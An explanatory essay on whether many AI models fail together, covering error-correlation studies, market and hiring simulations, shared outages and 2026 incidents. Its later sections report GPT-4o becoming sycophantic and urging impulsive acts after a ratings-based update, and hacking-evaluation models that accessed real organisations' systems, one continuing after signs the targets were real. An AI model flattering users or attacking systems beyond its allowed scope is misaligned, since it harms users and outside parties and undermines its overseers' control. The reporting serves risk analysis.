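The main objection to all these results is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose that 80 of the 100 questions in the earlier test are easy and each model gets 5 percent of them wrong, while the other 20 are hard and each model gets 80 percent of them wrong. Each model still gets 80 right overall. Even if the models' mistakes on any given question are independent, both will be wrong on about 13 questions (80 × 0.05² + 20 × 0.8²). That is more than the 12 in the original example, which had looked like strong evidence of a shared fault.

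Tempting wrong answers have a similar effect. Suppose models that get a question wrong choose one of the three wrong options 70 percent of the time, another 20 percent and the last 10 percent. Two independent models that both get it wrong will then choose the same option 54 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), which is not far from the 60 percent that Kim and colleagues found on HELM. Mistakes in the answer key can also mislead, because every model that gives the right answer will appear to make the same error. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their measure doesn't account for some questions being harder than others or some wrong answers being closer to the truth.

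Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty explained why better models make more similar mistakes. They concluded that it probably didn't, since mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions. But difficulty could still explain much of the similarity found among models of every ability.

In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) tried to remove the effect of question difficulty. The study appeared on the website Future Shock without peer review and credits a bot as co-author. Across 395 models and 27,842 questions, Zinner found a high median CAPA of 0.498. After Zinner adjusted for estimates of how hard each question was and how sharply it separated strong models from weak ones, the median correlation was −0.018, which is practically zero. However, only about 4 percent of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to be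 included. When Zinner gave ten models 1,500 new questions, a small positive correlation between models from different families remained.

A more careful test comes from Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Nikhil Garg also worked on Kim and colleagues' study, and the new paper reanalyses data from the same two leaderboards. It uses a method from educational testing, which estimates the chance that a model gets an item right as

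Φ(a × ability + d)

where d is higher for easier items, a is how much ability matters, and Φ turns any number into a probability. Jo and colleagues subtracted this predicted chance from what each model actually did and checked whether the remainders for two models still moved together. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method also allows for tempting wrong answers. The correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

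A second experiment showed why this result doesn't settle the matter in favour of the objection. The method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. Suppose that every model in a study was trained on texts that get Portuguese tax law wrong. The models will all fail the questions on it, the method will rate those questions as very hard, and the shared fault won't show up in the results. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the mistakes looked unrelated, although these models probably have a lot in common. The correlation appeared as they added other companies' models. The same thing happened with much simpler statistical models that predicted people's incomes.

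Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of shared mistakes. Researchers therefore have to decide, before looking at the data, which kinds of agreement to attribute to difficulty rather than to a shared fault. For HELM, they couldn't tell whether the models were independent or too similar for the method to detect a shared fault. For Hugging Face, they concluded that some monoculture exists. The models there fell into two groups that matched their developers and model families, but not their overall accuracy or their strength in particular subjects.

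Questions with numerical answers can also show whether models err in the same direction. If a question is merely hard, independent guesses should fall on both sides of the truth. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares 15 small models on questions that require a rough estimate of a quantity. The models tended to be too high or too low on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69 after adjusting for the size of the true answer. Averaging all 15 left the bias about as large as before, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of almost four. Errors in the answer key explained little of the shared bias. People also misjudge some quantities in the same direction, so the bias may partly come from what people have written.

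Difficulty probably accounts for a large part of the raw figures, so the 42 and 60 percent don't measure the share of mistakes that come from common faults. But some shared error seems to remain after adjusting for difficulty, and the adjustment can hide more. Nobody has a reliable estimate of r for the leading models in ordinary use.

### People whom every model fails

When every model misreads a patient's scan, asking a second model doesn't protect the patient, whether the scan is hard to read or the models learned from the same flawed data. A model trained on different data may help if the flawed data caused the error, but if no model can read the scan correctly, only a different kind of check will help, such as a person or another test.

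People and models may find different cases hard. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study that compared three models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin. The models were all correct or all wrong more often than chance predicts on darker skin, and slightly less often than chance predicts on lighter skin. The dermatologists showed no such racial difference.

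The same researchers studied nine commercial systems for analysing text, images and speech between 2020 and 2022, before the firms selling them relied much on language models. In every setting, all the systems failed the same person more often than chance predicts. When one system improved, the gains went mostly to people whom the other systems already served well. Such improvements raise average accuracy but do little for people whom every system fails, such as a speaker whom no voice assistant understands.

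Gaps in shared training data can cause different models to make the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) considers a small group of well-qualified applicants who may be missing from the data. Suppose the group makes up one applicant in 1,000, and a model rejects its members unless it has seen at least one in training. A random sample of 1,000 past applicants has a 37 percent chance of including none (0.999^1000). If five firms train their models on the same sample, that is also the chance that all five reject the group. If each firm has its own sample, the chance is 0.37^5, or about 0.7 percent. In both cases each model is accurate for nearly everyone, and a few members of the group would look like hard questions on an exam that included them.

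Cohen and colleagues show that retraining on the same sample can help when a model's mistake is partly due to chance in training. When people are missing from the sample, developers need more data about them because retraining on the same sample can't help.

### Programs that people wrote separately

Engineers faced the same problem in the late 1970s, when some of them proposed N-version programming. In this method, separate teams each write a program to the same specification, and the programs vote on each result. The method assumes that the programs fail independently, so it has the same weakness as layered safeguards.

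Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They ran 27 programs, written independently by people at two universities, on a million test inputs each. The individual programs were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. In a passage quoted by the engineer Jack Ganssle, Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99 percent confidence level, but limited the conclusion to "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment".

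Some supporters of N-version programming attacked Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two accused these critics of inaccuracy. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied the same programs further in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* and offered a formal model of why the programs failed together. They concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to prevent shared failures.

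The 27 programs had no common author or training data, so the experiment shows that separate development isn't enough to make failures independent. Voting can still reduce errors. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and all three fail together in a tenth of those cases, the vote goes wrong on only about one input in 10,000. Interest in the method has revived, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program. But a firm that asks one model for all the versions has less reason to expect independent failures than Knight and Leveson had.

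### From exam questions to daily use

Most of this evidence comes from short questions with one correct answer. Firms use models to write letters, search records and carry out tasks with many steps, where it is much harder to tell whether two models have made the same mistake. Firms also give their models different instructions, documents and tools, which Tieman and Markou note might make the models' failures either more or less independent.

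An exam also gives every mistake the same weight. Two models that share half of their errors on an exam might share almost none of the errors that cost a bank money, or all of them. To find out, the bank would have to test both models on its own past cases and weight each mistake by its cost.

Ordinary exams don't include inputs designed to mislead. When Zinner gave models severely conflicting instructions, they failed together about 4.3 times as often. The study doesn't show how common such conflicts are in practice, but models from many firms could also fail together after reading the same misleading document, even if their mistakes on an ordinary test were unrelated.

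Finally, exam results show whether two models fail on the same questions, whereas the danger in the example of the thousand firms was that they would fail on the same day. Suppose that every model misreads a rare kind of tax form. If a few of these forms arrive each week at different offices, staff can correct the mistakes. But if the government changes the rules and a million people send in the form on the same morning, every office has the problem at once. The models would get the same exam score in both cases. Estimating the risk would require dated records of mistakes from many organisations, most of which would probably be reluctant to share them.

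## Do shared mistakes add up to system-wide harm?

Models can share many mistakes without harming anyone beyond the people who get the wrong answers. Whether the harm spreads depends on what people do with those answers and whether one decision changes the conditions for the next. Economists have studied this in hiring, where a shared mistake mostly changes who gets a job, and in financial markets, where every trade moves a price that others react to. Nearly all the evidence comes from theory and simulations.

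### A better algorithm that leaves firms worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that firms can make worse decisions overall if they all adopt a more accurate algorithm, even if nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each can use its own recruiter's ranking or buy a more accurate one from a vendor, which sells both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

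An invented example shows the effect. Suppose three candidates would be worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm, and every ranking is either correct or exactly reversed. The vendor's ranking is correct 80 percent of the time. Each recruiter's ranking is correct 70 percent of the time, independently of the other's.

If both firms buy the vendor's ranking, they hire people worth 12 in total when it is correct and 2 when it is upside down, an average of 10. If each relies on its own recruiter, the rankings are both correct 49 percent of the time (total 12), both wrong 9 percent of the time (total 2), and different 42 percent of the time. When they differ, one firm hires the best candidate and the other the worst, for a total of 10, so the overall average is 10.26. The recruiters do better as a pair because both firms overlook the best candidate only 9 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent when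 they use the vendor's ranking.

The table shows the average value of one firm's hire.

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 5.13 | 4.82 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 5.82 | 5.00 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. So both buy it, and each ends up with 5.00 instead of 5.13.

The loss is small here and in most of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. With three candidates and one common kind of random error, the loss was about 4 percent. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average fell from 0.552 to 0.551. In one standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm made no difference. An accurate enough algorithm also makes up for the loss of independence. If the vendor in the example were right 90 percent of the time, the total would rise to 11. But the loss can be severe if a bad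 hire costs a firm more than the person produces.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, a later paper by Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026; a different Kleinberg), puts an upper limit on the damage. It proves that, for any number of firms and rankings, the best achievable total is at most twice what the firms get when each chooses for itself. The proof assumes that no hire has a negative value and that rankings put any two candidates in the right order more often than the wrong one. If rankings can violate the second condition badly enough, there is no limit. A shared fault that consistently ranked some strong candidates below weak ones would violate it, so the proof is least reassuring about the kind of failure that worried Leike.

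Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, studied larger markets in which applicants also choose between offers. One of their simulations had 1,000 applicants, 25 firms and 500 openings. When the firms judged applicants independently, an applicant needed only one of 25 estimates to be high enough. Strong applicants nearly always got one, so the firms hired almost nobody else, even though each firm's estimates were unreliable. When the firms shared one estimate, one unlucky score kept an applicant out of every firm, and some weaker applicants were hired.

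But an applicant with a high shared score got offers from every firm and could take the job she liked best. So applicants got jobs they liked more, on average, while the firms hired less able people. In both cases 500 people found no job, but more of them were strong applicants when the firms shared an estimate. Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, which used real models, gave similar results. Peng and Garg assumed a fixed number of jobs and didn't examine what happens when the shared estimate is biased against a particular group.

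One firm's bad hire doesn't make the next firm's ranking any worse, so the damage doesn't grow from firm to firm as it would in a collapse.

### Traders that think alike

Financial markets are different because every sale lowers the price that other traders see. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested language models as traders and split each trade into two parts. The first part responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, so it pushes the price toward that value. The second part might respond to a recent trend or an analyst's opinion. If the second part is correlated across models, it doesn't fully cancel out when many of them trade, and the market has a correlation floor like the one in the thousand-firm example.

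They gave seven models 64 market scenarios that varied the price gap, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They averaged each model's answers over five attempts, removed the part that the price gap explained, and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. The more capable the two models were on general tests, the more alike they behaved. Capability and having the same provider together explained about half of the variation between pairs, but the provider effect wasn't statistically significant. A single model's variance was 0.021, and averaging more models couldn't bring it below 0.010, so averaging even a large number of them would be about as good as averaging two independent ones.

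The result fits the exam studies, in which better models also made more similar mistakes, but it is less certain than it looks. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs, so the observations aren't independent and the reported significance is probably too strong. The remaining part of a trade also isn't necessarily a mistake, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge. Two capable models that both respond sensibly to an analyst's opinion would count as correlated, and a weak model that misreads it would lower the correlation.

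Ross and colleagues then built a market with one asset. Its true value jumped from 100 to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after another third. Some traders were copies of one language model, and the rest bought and sold at random. As the share of language models rose, the price stayed closer to the true value. With only language models trading, the price was off by about 1.3 to 2.1 on average, depending on the model. Because the models agreed and were mostly right, they corrected the price faster. Ross and colleagues still called the outcome mixed because the models also made the market less stable at its worst moments.

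The benefit disappeared when every model read the same misleading commentary. Each round included eight messages claiming that the information about the asset's true value was 25 to 30 percent too high and that traders should use a lower figure. With only language models trading, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. When the true value rose, the models treated the asset as overpriced and sold it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. With the same amount of mixed, neutral commentary, all three models tested traded in the right direction every time.

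The experiment shows that language models can go from stabilising a market to harming it without any change in the models themselves, but it doesn't show how likely this is. Ross and colleagues ran each condition with misleading commentary only three times, in a simple market where nobody could profit by working out that the messages were false. In a real market, some traders would probably ignore the messages or bet against them. The researchers also gave the models the same message, so the models' errors were bound to coincide. Because each market contained copies of only one model, the experiment can't show whether a mixture of models would have resisted better.

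### Shared opinions and shared rules

People can also let automated advisers trade their savings for them. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market where many clients do this. Each client's agent predicts which shares will do well, proposes a portfolio, checks the risk and places the trades. Kohli used the returns of 20 large American companies from 1990 to 2022 and assumed that the agents managed 5 percent of the market in the standard case.

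Kohli first worked out how alike the agents' views would be. One provider had about 80 percent of worldwide chatbot use, and two randomly chosen clients would use the same provider 66 percent of the time. Kohli assumed that 40 percent of the variation in an agent's views came from the client's own circumstances. Of the rest, 48 percent was common to all models, a figure taken from Ross and colleagues' floor. The correlation between two clients' views is then

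0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49

Millions of clients with this correlation have about as much variety of opinion as two independent investors (1/0.49 ≈ 2). If the clients were spread over a very large number of providers, the 0.66 would fall towards zero, but the equivalent number of independent investors would rise only to about 3.5.

Such uniform opinions did not cause market crashes in the simulation. An agent that likes one share usually buys it by selling another. When many agents agree, they buy the same shares and push those prices too far, while the market as a whole hardly moves.

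Market-wide selling came from automatic safety rules. Half of the agents reduced their clients' holdings when prices became more volatile, and 30 percent had a rule to halve them after a 15 percent loss. These rules make sense for each client, but they make many agents sell at once. When the agents managed 5 percent of the market, their trades pushed it down by at least 1.4 percent in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods. When they managed 15 percent, the fall was at least 2.2 percent. These falls were about one and a half to two times as large as those caused by automated advisers that held the same views but reviewed each client only once a month, on different days.

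Kohli then tested several remedies. The table shows how each changed the size of these extreme falls, with 95 percent intervals.

| Remedy | Change in extreme falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | 0% (±5) |
| Advice much more tailored to each client | +6% (±3) |
| A large amount of random noise added to agents' views | +12% (±4) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
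| A cap on automated trading on busy days | −35% (±4) |
| Different safety-rule settings for different clients | −52% (±6) |
| The cap, slower trades and varied settings together | −63% (±4) |

Adding ten equal providers and more tailored advice to the combination in the last row brought no further reduction. The combination had no measurable cost to clients. Random noise, which Ross and colleagues had suggested might make models less alike, made matters worse and cost clients money.

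The number of providers mattered much more when a single provider went wrong. Kohli gave one provider's agents a false, pessimistic message for five days. The market fell by about 1.05 percent when that provider served 80 percent of clients, and by 0.19 percent when it served 10 percent. But when the message reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2 percent whether there was one dominant provider or ten equal ones. Spreading clients across providers therefore protects against one provider's faults, but not against bad information that reaches all of them.

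Kohli also replayed past crises with the agents managing 10 percent of the market. In the crash of 2020, these shares fell by about 40 percent, and the agents would have deepened the fall by a further 8.6 percentage points. They wouldn't have deepened the long decline of 2008, because they sold early and bought back before the market reached its lowest point. The agents did the most damage in fast crashes, when other investors had little time to absorb their sales.

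The finding that shared views don't cause market-wide selling depends partly on how Kohli built the agents. They follow fixed rules and mostly use their views to choose between shares. A real language model that read alarming news might advise every client to sell everything, and the shared opinion would then cause market-wide selling directly. Other investors appear only through a formula for how trades move prices, so nobody in the simulation spots a bargain and buys. Kohli is an independent researcher working alone, and nobody has yet tested the simulation against real trades by such agents, because there are too few of them.

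In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) reach a conclusion closer to the case for a pause. The two Federal Reserve economists argue mathematically that adding agents or improving monitoring can't reduce the risk from many agents sharing one model below a certain level. They conclude that society has to limit dependence on any single model before problems occur. But the claim about monitoring assumes that review can't stop an irreversible action in time, which may be true of a payment that leaves the bank within a second but is false of a sale that a rule has spread over five days. Their numbers are illustrative, so they don't show how high the minimum risk is.

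### When the harm doesn't appear

Correlated errors in models harm human judgment only if people adopt them. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for such adoption on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones (3/(1 + 2 × 0.77)).

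As with the exam results, some of this correlation must come from hard questions. Spiro measured each error by subtracting the outcome, scored as 0 or 1, from the forecast, so two people who said 50 percent before every coin toss would have perfectly correlated errors.

To see whether people had absorbed the models' errors, Spiro compared the crowd's forecasts on 179 questions shortly before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 with its forecasts about two months after. The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' answers, but it had also moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced the crowd (p = 0.36).

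This is weak evidence that people resist the models' mistakes. The study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and few forecasters could have been relying on ChatGPT two months after its launch. Metaculus users also forecast unusually well. On a scale where zero is perfect and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, the crowd scored 0.084 and the best model 0.161, so the forecasters had little reason to copy a model. A small business owner who asks a chatbot whether interest rates will rise has more reason to rely on its answer.

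Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT, the crowd overestimated the chances of events in much the same subject areas as the models did. The comparison covers only five areas, but it suggests models may have learned some of these errors from people. If so, replacing human advisers with models wouldn't necessarily add new shared mistakes, but it might make old ones harder to correct, because fewer people would disagree.

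Another fear is that AI traders will copy one another. In February 2025 Michael Barr, then the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned that generative AI could lead to herding and amplify market swings, according to Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025). Later that year two Fed economists, Hansen and Lee, tested part of this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025) by repeating classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. In these experiments, each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value and can also see how the market has moved. A trader who ignores a good hint and follows the market is herding.

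The language models herded less than people, relying mainly on their own information rather than on market trends. Hansen and Lee concluded that AI advice might lead to fewer price bubbles. But when they explicitly told the models to maximise profit, the models could be led to follow the market where that was the best strategy. They also found that the models had picked up some human biases.

Similar experiments have given mixed results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models kept prices near the true value in a kind of market where people often create bubbles. However, *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that language models show many of the patterns economists have found in human investors. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which describes a market with six traders, finds that different models behave very differently and suggests that earlier markets may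 have looked stable because their traders weren't varied enough.

The herding experiment tests only one cause of correlated failure, traders copying one another, and it gives each trader a separate hint. Traders who never copy anyone can still sell at the same moment if they all read the same false report, as they did in Ross and colleagues' market. Haoyang Liu of the Dallas Fed noted in a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* that AI could make herding more or less common, and that herding could make markets more or less stable.

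### When agreement helps and when it harms

Agreement between models stabilises a system when the models are mostly right and acting on their advice corrects an error. A thousand traders who all notice that a share is too cheap will raise its price sooner than a thousand who disagree. It also helps if the models draw on separate sources, because a false report then misleads only some of them. The danger is greatest when the models share a source, the source is wrong, and everyone can act on it before anyone checks it.

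Shared behaviour can also do harm when no model has made a mistake. An agent that sells because prices have become volatile is doing what its client wants, and the harm comes from how many others do the same on that day. Each sale may then set off further sales. If every 1 percent fall triggers selling that pushes the price down by a further k percent, an initial fall grows to

total fall = initial fall / (1 − k)

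With k = 0.5, a 2 percent fall becomes 4 percent, and with k = 0.9 it becomes 20 percent. Kohli used this formula for a simplified market. In the full simulation, k stayed small because each additional sale moved the price less than the one before. Most of the damage came from many agents selling at once in response to a common cause, and little from a cascade. Varying the rules' settings helped so much because it made the agents sell on different days.

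Many uses of language models lack this kind of interaction. For example, one office's misreading of a tax form doesn't make another office's any worse. But decisions do interact when people compete for something limited. Suppose a city's hospitals have 500 emergency beds and usually fill 450 of them. If one clinic's model mistakenly sends ten patients with harmless chest pain to hospital, the hospitals can cope. But if twenty clinics' models make the same mistake in the same week, 200 extra patients arrive, and people with real heart attacks have to wait.

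## What has happened when many users depended on one model

The researchers designed the simulations so that every firm or trader relied on a model. Real organisations have adopted language models unevenly. By late 2026 there was also a short record of what happens when a widely used model stops working or begins to behave badly.

### Use and dependence

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. WeWork's analysis of the same survey, which appeared in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*, found that the share rose from 17.7 percent in January to 21.7 percent by July. TechInformed reported that the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis found a share of just over 21 percent in the second quarter.

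Figures from before November 2025 aren't comparable with later ones. Until then, the survey question covered only the use of AI in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026). It now covers any business function. A plumber who used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no in October 2025 and yes in December. The question also covers AI in general, so some firms that say yes may not use a language model.

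Counting firms understates how widely AI is used, because larger firms are more likely to use it. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* puts adoption at around 37 percent among businesses with at least 250 employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on a special supplement to the survey, found that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but that these firms employed 32 percent of the workforce. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 percent used AI.

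All these figures measure use rather than dependence. The same paper found that 57 percent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer functions, such as sales, so only about 8 percent of all firms (43 percent of the 18 percent using AI) used it in four or more. But a firm might use a model in six departments and lose only a little time without it, while another might use one only to approve payments and be unable to open when it is down. To measure dependence, a survey would have to ask how long a firm could keep operating if its model stopped working.

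Supply is more concentrated for individuals than for businesses. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported in spring 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and Sam Altman put the number at 800 million that October. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic received 40 percent of business spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. If these figures are right, two randomly chosen dollars of that spending would go to the same developer about 28 percent of the time (0.40² + 0.27² + 0.21²), compared with 66 percent for two random chatbot users in Kohli's simulation. But market shares don't show whether rival developers rent the same data centres or send their traffic through the same network.

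### Outages at several developers at once

On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare stopped many people from reaching ChatGPT or Claude, although nothing was wrong with either model. Cloudflare stores copies of websites in data centres around the world and delivers each visitor the nearest copy. About 20 percent of the world's websites use it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025).

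Cloudflare's chief executive explained the cause the same day in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025). Engineers had changed the permissions on a database, which then wrote duplicate entries into a file that Cloudflare's software used to tell automated visitors from human ones. The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit in the software, which crashed wherever the file arrived. Cloudflare produced a new file every few minutes, and at first only some were faulty, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers initially suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and the disruption lasted about five and a half hours.

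The online shopping platform Shopify also had problems that day. A shop that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT might have lost both, along with its own website.

A second joint outage, on 3 September 2026, is harder to explain. Claude began returning errors at about 6:23 a.m. Pacific time, and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, went down within minutes. ChatGPT followed more than an hour later. Anthropic reported Claude's full recovery at 9:16, and Grok was down for about three and a half hours. OpenAI fixed a routing error after 34 minutes but then had a second period of errors, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

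SpaceXAI blamed a failure at its data centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", whom it didn't name. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceXAI. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reported that the deal covered the entire capacity of one data centre. Anthropic said only that an infrastructure problem had caused its outage. The Grok and Claude outages therefore probably had a common cause, but this is unconfirmed.

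OpenAI's routing error may have coincided with the other outages by chance. Some users suggested instead that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it, which would make its failure part of a cascade. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no failures in their cloud services that day, and Cloudflare said its network was working normally.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three services has a serious disruption on one day in 20. If the disruptions were independent, all three would occur on the same day about once in 8,000 days, or every 22 years. But if one failure in Memphis took down two of the services, the chance of the third being disrupted that day would be 1 in 20. A match within two hours would be less likely, but still not astonishing. The joint outage is therefore good evidence that at least two of the services shared something, but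 weak evidence that all three did.

The outage also shows the limits of using several suppliers. Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several developers, blamed its problems on the failures of Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed*. A customer with a second contract at Google would probably have done better, since Google's Gemini had only minor trouble. The website Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, its most for that service in over a year. But it counts only people who report a problem, so the figure doesn't show how many lost access or how much work they lost.

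### A flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which hundreds of millions of people used. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several qualities and strengthening the behaviour that scores well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

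The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This is the clearest public case of one developer's change causing the same bad behaviour for a huge number of users at once. Nobody knows how much harm it did. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users had made a decision during those days that they later regretted, that would be 5,000 people. Nobody could have traced any of those decisions to the update by looking at that decision alone.

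OpenAI released the new version to everyone in about a day, but a slower release might not have helped. The company had already tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and their approval was part of the problem. The flattery was easy to notice once people began comparing answers in public. An update that made the model slightly too optimistic about house prices could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

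### Degraded answers at Anthropic

In early August 2025, users began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse, but Anthropic couldn't tell these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation only in late August and found three separate bugs, which it described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

The first bug began on 5 August and sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 percent of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between its servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of requests went to the wrong servers. A second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was in a shortcut for finding the most probable next words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Engineers had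 added a workaround for a rounding problem in December 2024, and it had accidentally hidden this bug. They exposed the bug when they fixed the rounding and removed the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it.

About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the first bug had at least one request go to the wrong servers. A small error rate can affect that many people. Even at the original rate of 0.8 percent, someone who sent 45 requests would have had a 30 percent chance of at least one going to the wrong servers (1 − 0.992^45), if each request had been independent. But a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to return to it with the next. Some people therefore got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

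Individual customers had little chance of detecting the bug. Suppose 5 percent of a model's answers are normally bad and a fault raises this to 5.8 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change with an ordinary statistical test, a firm would have to check about 12,000 answers from before the fault and 12,000 from after it. At 200 answers a day, checking them all would take four months. Anthropic, the developer, sees far more answers, but its privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. Its own tests also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

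Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix to all platforms on 18 September, more than six weeks after the bug first appeared. All three bugs were faults in the software and machines that ran the model. They didn't change the trained model, although to customers it seemed to have become less intelligent. The first bug affected at most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004 percent through Google's. So two firms that use the same model may be less exposed to a common fault if they reach it through different companies, though this wouldn't protect them from a bad update to the model itself.

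### One contractor and four developers

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered outside organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking abilities. Reports came out one company at a time, and they looked like evidence that rival developers' models had all begun to misbehave in the same way.

The cases had a common cause outside the models. All four developers had used the same contractor, Irregular, whose test environment was supposed to be isolated from the internet but was connected to it. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for the firm confirmed that the same security issues caused Google's incidents and those at the other laboratories. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) concludes that the pattern that had alarmed people was mostly one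 problem at one supplier.

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained access to real systems at three organisations. One of these incidents also affected 15 outside computers. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic discovered them only in late July, when it began checking its records after the attack on Hugging Face. The two organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. The faults were easy to find and repair once somebody looked. Anthropic identified all three incidents within about a day. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reported the chief executive's statement that Irregular had corrected the error the same day. Irregular then cut off all internet access for the models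 it tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. It has an interest in that conclusion, but the facts mostly support it. Its models were doing an exercise in which they had to break into a system, and they had been wrongly told that they had no internet access, so they mistook real companies for part of the exercise. The test ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its public products.

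The models' behaviour still mattered. When signs appeared that the targets were real, the oldest Anthropic model involved carried on. The second suspected they were real but then concluded they weren't, and the newest stopped. Google's model also stopped, according to Sabin. These differences are some evidence that models in the same situation don't always fail together, but there were too few cases to tell how often they would.

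Irregular's error can't explain every incident. OpenAI also reported a case from tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* noted. Irregular was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026).

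Developers hire outside testers as an independent check. In this case four rivals had hired the same firm, so one mistake undermined the check for all of them.
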